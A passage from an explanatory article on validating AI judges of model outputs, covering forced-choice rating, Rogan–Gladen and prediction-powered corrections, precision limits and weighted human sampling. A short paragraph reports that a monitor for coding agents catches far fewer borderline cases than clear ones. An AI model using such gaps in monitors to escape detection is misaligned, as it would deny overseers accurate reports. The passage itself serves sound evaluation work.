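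An invented example shows how forced choice can affect which judge is selected. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 are clearly toxic, 700 are clearly harmless and 200 could go either way. When raters must choose, they label the 200 arguable replies "not toxic", so the golden set has a true rate of 10%. One judge treats the arguable replies as the raters do, misses 10 of the clearly toxic ones and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. A second judge labels all the clear cases correctly but labels every arguable reply "toxic".

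| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Reported rate | 10% | 30% |

The first judge wins on every score. But if the evaluator wants to know what share of replies a reasonable person could call toxic, only the second judge gives the right answer, 30%. Replacing accuracy or F1 with balanced accuracy doesn't help, because the golden set no longer shows which replies were arguable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels don't in general determine raters' response sets, even if raters never make mistakes. The exception is a task that offers an option for every possible set, such as "maybe" for raters who would accept both "yes" and "no".

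Decision consistency and estimation bias measure the consequences of choosing a judge. Decision consistency is the share of items on which the judge and the human raters would make the same decision, which matters when the judge filters content. Estimation bias is the error in the reported rate, calculated as the share of items the judge counts as positive minus the share the raters count as positive. An item counts as positive if the share of raters who would accept the positive label reaches a cutoff, such as one half.

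One study used simulated tasks to compare judges chosen by several measures of agreement with human raters. Some measures were categorical, such as the share of items on which the judge matches the raters' most common answer. Others compared the full spread of answers, or the response sets. The categorical measures became unreliable when people and judges resolved ambiguous items in opposite directions, for example when people leaned towards "not toxic" and the judge towards "toxic". Forced-choice labels alone aren't enough to detect this. Even without a judge, these labels gave lower estimates of how common a property was than response sets did.

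Careless labelling affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did, even when raters gave the wrong response set 30% of the time, because every candidate was assessed against the same flawed labels. It had a bigger effect on estimated rates, particularly when the raters' mistakes leaned towards one answer. The number of raters mattered more than careless labelling. With one rating per item, decisions differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. One rating per item on a task that included an option for every response set worked as well as three on an ambiguous task.

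Guerdan and colleagues then tested five older commercial models on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One rating option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows what share of the raters who picked it would also have accepted "toxic". They call this share β and repeated the comparison for values from 0 to 0.4. With a cutoff of one half, a comment counts as toxic if at least 50% of raters called it toxic when β is 0, or about 29% when β is 0.3 (our arithmetic, treating the two toxic options as one).

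The table shows the decision consistency of the judge chosen using each measure. The middle measure is the average squared difference between the judge's and the raters' response sets.

| β | Chosen by agreement with the most common label | Chosen by response sets | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
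| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The headline result is that the usual approach can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the alternative. That matches the row for β = 0.3, where 0.55 is about 34% below 0.84. But when β is 0.2 or less, the usual approach selects the best judge, and the response-set measure in the table does much worse. At β = 0, the response-set measure selects Mistral Small, which makes the same decision as the raters on only 6% of comments. So the advantage of response sets here depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the data.

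The same model, Mistral Small, reaches a consistency of 1.00 when β is 0.4. Because it goes from almost always wrong to always right on the same comments when only β changes, it may be giving nearly the same answer to all of them. If so, its perfect score means no more than the high accuracy of a judge that passes everything. The 34% is a loss in decision consistency, which is a form of accuracy, not a 34% error in an estimated rate.

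The expanded version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., NeurIPS 2025), covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. This is stronger evidence than a result from one dataset, though 31% is again the largest loss, not a typical one.

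## Can the reported rate be corrected, and does the choice of classifier still matter?

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate can be worked out from the reported one. The reported rate, q, is the judge's false-positive rate plus J times the true rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J gives:

x = (q + specificity − 1) / J

The reference judge's reported rate for the first model is 6.7%, so the numerator is 0.067 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.017, and dividing by 0.85 gives the true rate of 2%. The same calculation corrects the second model's rate from 8.4% to 4%, which restores the 2-point gap and the ratio of 2. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

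The correction works for any judge with a J above zero. The two mirror-image judges with a J of 0.80 reported 16.6% and 6.6% for the same true rate, and the formula turns both figures into 2%. An evaluator who corrects the rate therefore doesn't need a judge whose raw count is close to the true one. The choice of judge still matters because some judges leave the corrected rate much more uncertain than others.

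### How precise is a corrected rate?

Dividing by J magnifies the chance variation in q as well as the signal. If the judge labels n responses and its error rates are known exactly, the variance of the corrected rate is q(1 − q) / (n · J²). Replacing J with its expression in terms of the Matthews correlation, M, gives:

variance = x(1 − x) / (n · M²)

With n correct labels, the variance would be x(1 − x) / n, so n of the judge's labels give the same variance as M²n correct ones. Accuracy and F1 don't appear in the formula. At a true rate of 2%, the reference judge has a Matthews correlation (M) of 0.48, so 1,000 of its labels give the same variance as about 227 correct labels.

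*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general result for an evaluator who has both human and judge labels. If the judge's error rates are known, rearranging the paper's formula shows that n human labels and k judge labels together are as informative as n + M²k human labels.

This changes the conclusion about the two real judges of safety violations that Collot and colleagues compared. Judge B had higher accuracy and F1, and its raw rate was much closer to the true one. But M² is about 0.18 for both judges, so their corrected rates would be about equally precise (our arithmetic).

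### Why errors in specificity matter most

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from a golden set, and small mistakes can change the corrected rate a lot. Suppose the reference judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, reports a rate of 6.7%, which corrects to 2%. If the evaluator estimates the specificity as 0.96, the corrected rate is 3.1%, and if they estimate it as 0.94, the corrected rate is 0.8%. If they have the right specificity but estimate the sensitivity as 0.80, the corrected rate is 2.3%.

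Lee and colleagues use a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. The golden set has m₀ harmless responses and m₁ violations:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − x)² · specificity · (1 − specificity)/m₀ + x² · sensitivity · (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

When x is small, multiplying by x² makes the sensitivity term almost zero, while multiplying by (1 − x)² barely changes the specificity term. With the original golden set of 980 harmless responses and 20 violations, and another 1,000 responses labelled by the judge, the corrected rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. If the judge labels 100,000 responses instead, the margin only falls to 1.6 points, and 95% of the remaining variance comes from the specificity term.

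Almost all the uncertainty in J itself came from the 20 violations, so a golden set that is good for comparing judges by J can be poor for correcting a rare rate. With 1,000 human labels split equally between violations and harmless responses, the margin would be 2.2 points even with unlimited judge labels. The best split, about 36 harmless responses for each violation, would reduce it to 1.6 points (our arithmetic).

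Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then choosing the split from the judge's estimated error rates and its reported rate. Their rule assumes that the judge is nearly perfect, so that q is close to x. For the reference judge at a true rate of 2%, the rule would give only about ten harmless responses per violation, because q is more than three times x. The effect is small here, since the margin would still be below 1.7 points.

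A small J makes every term larger. At a J of 0.2, dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 25. The estimate of J can also be near zero or negative by chance, which can push the corrected rate far outside 0% to 100%. The reference judge has a milder version of this problem. In the example with 1,000 judge labels, about 5% of runs would give a negative corrected rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

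Another way to correct the reported rate is to measure the judge's net error. On the original golden set, people find violations in 2.0% of responses and the judge flags 6.7%, so the judge's rate is 4.7 points too high. The evaluator then subtracts 4.7 points from the judge's rate on the unlabelled traffic. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), and it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

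The two corrections are closely related. Let h be the violation rate that people find in the golden set, and g the rate that the judge reports on the same responses. Each method then has the form:

corrected rate = h + λ · (q − g)

The multiplier λ determines how far the estimate moves when the judge reports a different rate on the new traffic than on the golden set. PPI sets λ to 1. Rogan–Gladen sets it to 1/J, which undoes the judge's shrinking of the true difference between the two rates. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human count. PPI++, a later version of PPI, chooses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance.

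The table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the reference judge and for the stricter judge (sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.99) from the discussion of J, when the true rate is 2%. We assumed that the golden set is 1,000 responses drawn at random from the same traffic and that the judge has labelled an unlimited number of others.

| Method | λ, reference judge | Margin, reference judge | Margin, stricter judge |
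|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| PPI | 1 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 1.60 | 1.06 |

With the reference judge, both PPI and Rogan–Gladen give wider margins of error than the golden set's human labels alone. The stricter judge gives a narrower margin than the reference judge with every correction, although its J is lower (0.69 against 0.85). Its Matthews correlation is higher (0.63 against 0.48).

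Rogan–Gladen is useful when the golden set and the traffic have different true rates, because the other methods need those rates to match. On a balanced golden set, people label 50% of the items as violations and the reference judge flags 47.5%. If the true rate in ordinary traffic is 2% and the judge flags 6.7%, PPI gives 9.2% and PPI++ gives about 15%, both further from the true rate than the raw count. Rogan–Gladen gives 50 + (6.7 − 47.5) / 0.85, which is exactly 2%.

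Lee and colleagues found the same in a simulation. They held the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied the rate in the golden set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout. It requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, but the true rate can differ.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues worked out the most that a judge can add when the golden set is a random sample of the traffic. They compare the variance of the human labels alone with the variance of the best unbiased estimate that also uses the judge. The ratio is at most:

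1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the Matthews correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. For the reference judge at a true rate of 2%, the limit is 1.29, so 1,000 human labels could be worth at most 1,290, however many judge labels are added. For the stricter judge, the limit is 1.67.

They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it grades. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels. A model that follows a policy in 98% of its responses scores 98%. The reference judge is only 94.9% accurate, so this limit applies when it grades that model.

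The limit is a best case. When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no labels increased the gain, but it remained below two when the judge graded a stronger model. These models date from 2023 and 2024, though the proof doesn't depend on their age. A newer judge can exceed the limit if judging a task is much easier than doing it.

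The same threshold determines whether Rogan–Gladen is worth using on a new golden set from the same traffic. We derived from the variance formulas that, even with unlimited judge labels, it is more precise than the human labels alone only if M² is above one half. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% at a true rate of 50%, and about 98% at a true rate of 2%.

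Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers, and none met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, so whether a judge saves labels depends on the task as well as the judge.

### How the corrections compare on data

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing, if the golden set is a random sample of the same data. They also show that no method is more precise than PPI++ in large samples when the labels are yes or no. Maximum likelihood, which finds the true rate and error rates that best explain all the labels together, matches its precision.

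They tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4 was compared with three other models, on 414 to 494 pairs each, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the human votes as a golden set and hid the rest, then repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average widths of the 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were:

| Method | Interval width |
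|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27–30 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

The judges had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46, which explains Rogan–Gladen's poor result. But the best methods didn't gain much from the judges either. With 41 to 49 human votes and a win rate near 50%, we calculate that an ordinary 90% interval from those votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. Leaving the judge's count uncorrected was worse still, and in several comparisons the usual interval around the raw rate never contained the true win rate.

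Lee and colleagues got better results for Rogan–Gladen on older Chatbot Arena data. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. Both studies estimated pairwise win rates near the middle of the scale, so neither tested the corrections on a rare behaviour.

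Shen and colleagues try to improve the maximum-likelihood estimate from a small golden set by restricting the range of possible error rates. They calculate a 75% credible interval for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate, then search only within those ranges. This reduces the estimate's variance but can bias it.

The constraints reduced mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9%, about as much as 10% more human labels would. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and estimating the error rates separately in each group reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% on SafeRLHF, a dataset for measuring unsafe replies. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

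If the constraints are wrong, the estimate stays biased even as the data grow. When a behaviour is rare, most of this bias comes from error in the assumed false-positive rate. At a true rate of 2%, a given error in that rate shifts the estimate 49 times as much as the same error in sensitivity (our arithmetic from Shen and colleagues' formula). Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers error rates fixed at single values, not ranges estimated from the same human labels.

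### Checking a rate against a limit

Sometimes an evaluator needs only to show that a rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate the rate the judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit. For the reference judge and a limit of 1%, that is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.01, or 5.85%. They then lower this threshold to allow for chance variation in the count and uncertainty in both error rates, so that a model above the limit rarely passes.

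For a rare behaviour, that allowance can be larger than the whole range in which a model could pass. With the original golden set, 100,000 judge labels and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model, the threshold falls to about 4.7%. A model that never broke the policy would still get a reported rate of about 5% and fail. If people instead read 1,000 of that model's responses and found no violations, they could conclude with 95% confidence that its violation rate was below 1% (our arithmetic).

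Feng and colleagues compare their test with an ideal version that uses the judge's exact error rates. All the practical methods they tried, including the variants of PPI, did worse than this ideal. They acknowledge that their own test passes fewer good models than the PPI variants do, but evaluators can use it to see what kind of judge would do better.

### When error rates differ between models

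Human labels are expensive, but Rogan–Gladen can use one golden set to estimate the judge's error rates and correct every model's count, as long as the judge is equally sensitive and specific on all the models' outputs. PPI++ normally needs a separate golden set from each model.

Suppose two models have a true violation rate of 2%, but the reference judge's false-positive rate is 5% on the first and 7% on the second. The reported rates are then 6.7% and 8.7%. If the evaluator corrects both with the error rates from the first model, the results are 2.0% and 4.3%, and the second model seems to break the policy about twice as often. The correction slightly widens the false gap. Collecting more responses would narrow the confidence intervals but would not remove this error.

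Dorner and colleagues explain how such differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions itself and marks a model correct whenever their answers match. The judge is right on 80% of the questions. One model is right on the same 80% and another 5%, so its true accuracy is 85%. On the remaining 15%, both are wrong, so their answers match and the model's reported score is 95%. A second model is right on the judge's 80% and another 10%, so its true accuracy is 90%, but its reported score is also 90%. The more accurate model gets the lower score because the judge marks a model wrong on every question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

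They illustrated this on MMLU, using GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the answer key. They created two better, fictitious models by correcting some of the mistakes in Claude Sonnet's answers. Scored against GPT-4's key, the models ranked in reverse order. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B supplied the key for the ten models with the highest MMLU scores in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed. All these models are now old, but the problem can arise whenever models become better than the one judging them.

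Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared error rates on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and two other language models judged the answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated gap in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

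| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate golden sets | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Applying the shared correction to the raw count increased the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large as judge and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4 31B (our arithmetic), and the corrected intervals firmly excluded the right answer. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Mistral Large and 0.18 against 0.53 for Gemma 4 31B. Estimating the error rates separately removed the false confidence but left the intervals too wide to use.

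PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size by about 9 to 10 points. The overestimate was nearly the same with both judges, which suggests that much of it came from the labelled questions rather than the judges. When J is small, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, so an unusual set of labelled questions skews the estimate.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where the interval excluded zero with both judges, but not in mathematics, where it included zero. The two models' true scores in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. The confidence intervals for both corrected gaps excluded the true gap. A small golden set can easily fail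 to detect a difference in error rates that is large enough to reverse a close comparison.

Doctors call a similar problem spectrum bias. A test that performs well on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers may miss more patients with mild disease. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents had a recall of 97.6% on clear cases of severity 3 but 69% on borderline ones. If most cases in real work were borderline, an estimate corrected for 97.6% recall would still omit about 29% of the borderline cases, even without false alarms (our arithmetic).

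### When the judge reports zero

No correction can recover information that the judge's labels don't contain. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic quality check was supposed to flag the agent's faulty conversations. In one batch of 100, it flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled carts and order confirmations.

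If the automatic check flags nothing, its reported rate, measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate are all zero. J is then zero too, so the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes zero divided by zero, and any true rate would fit. PPI still gives an estimate, but it comes entirely from the defects that people found in the golden set.

Zhang and colleagues found that the zero arose because the final pass/fail result didn't use the language model's quality scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model had noted a suspected bug in 125, but all 220 passed. Its scoring scheme had no category for cart or confirmation errors, so the model recorded nearly all of them as problems with the brand's tone of voice.

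An evaluator could therefore treat the notes as the judge's labels instead of the final result, and measure how often they were right. We don't know how well this would work, because the 125 notes were not all checked against human labels. In batches where the check flagged something, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true defect rate was three to six times the reported one. This estimate is rough at best, because their measured sensitivity comes partly from the check catching 2 of 9 recurring failure patterns, whereas the correction needs the share of faulty conversations that the check caught.

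### Letting the judge choose what people read

An evaluator can also use the judge to decide which responses people should label, and then weight those labels to represent all the traffic. The estimate comes entirely from human labels, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's error rates or assume that they carry over from another model.

Suppose the reference judge labels 100,000 replies with a true violation rate of 2%. It flags 6,700, including 1,800 real violations, and leaves 200 violations among the other 93,300. People then label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged replies, chosen at random from each group. On average, they find violations in 26.9% of the flagged sample and 0.21% of the unflagged one. Weighting each by its group's share of the traffic gives:

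0.067 × 26.9% + 0.933 × 0.21% = 2.0%

The 95% margin of error is about 0.46 points, compared with 0.87 for 1,000 replies chosen at random. A random sample would need about 3,600 labels to match that margin (our arithmetic). This doesn't contradict the limit of 1.29 for the reference judge, which applies when people label a random sample of the traffic. Dorner and colleagues note that other sampling methods might do better.

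The same idea works with risk scores instead of yes/no labels. The evaluator gives replies with higher scores a higher chance of selection, but every reply must have some chance. Each selected reply then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so one with a 1% chance stands for 100 replies. Without these weights, the estimated violation rate would be far too high.

The reference judge is the better choice for this method, although the stricter judge was better for every correction in the earlier table. Even with the best division of the 1,000 labels between the two groups, the stricter judge gives a margin of 0.55 points, against 0.45 for the reference judge. The stricter judge's lower sensitivity leaves more violations in the large unflagged group, where people read only a small share of the replies.

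The margin of error is also approximate because it depends on those few unflagged violations. If people labelled 500 unflagged replies, they would find only about one violation on average, and each would represent 187 replies. In about a third of samples, they would find none and estimate a rate of about 1.8%, and nothing in the data would show that the judge had missed any violations.
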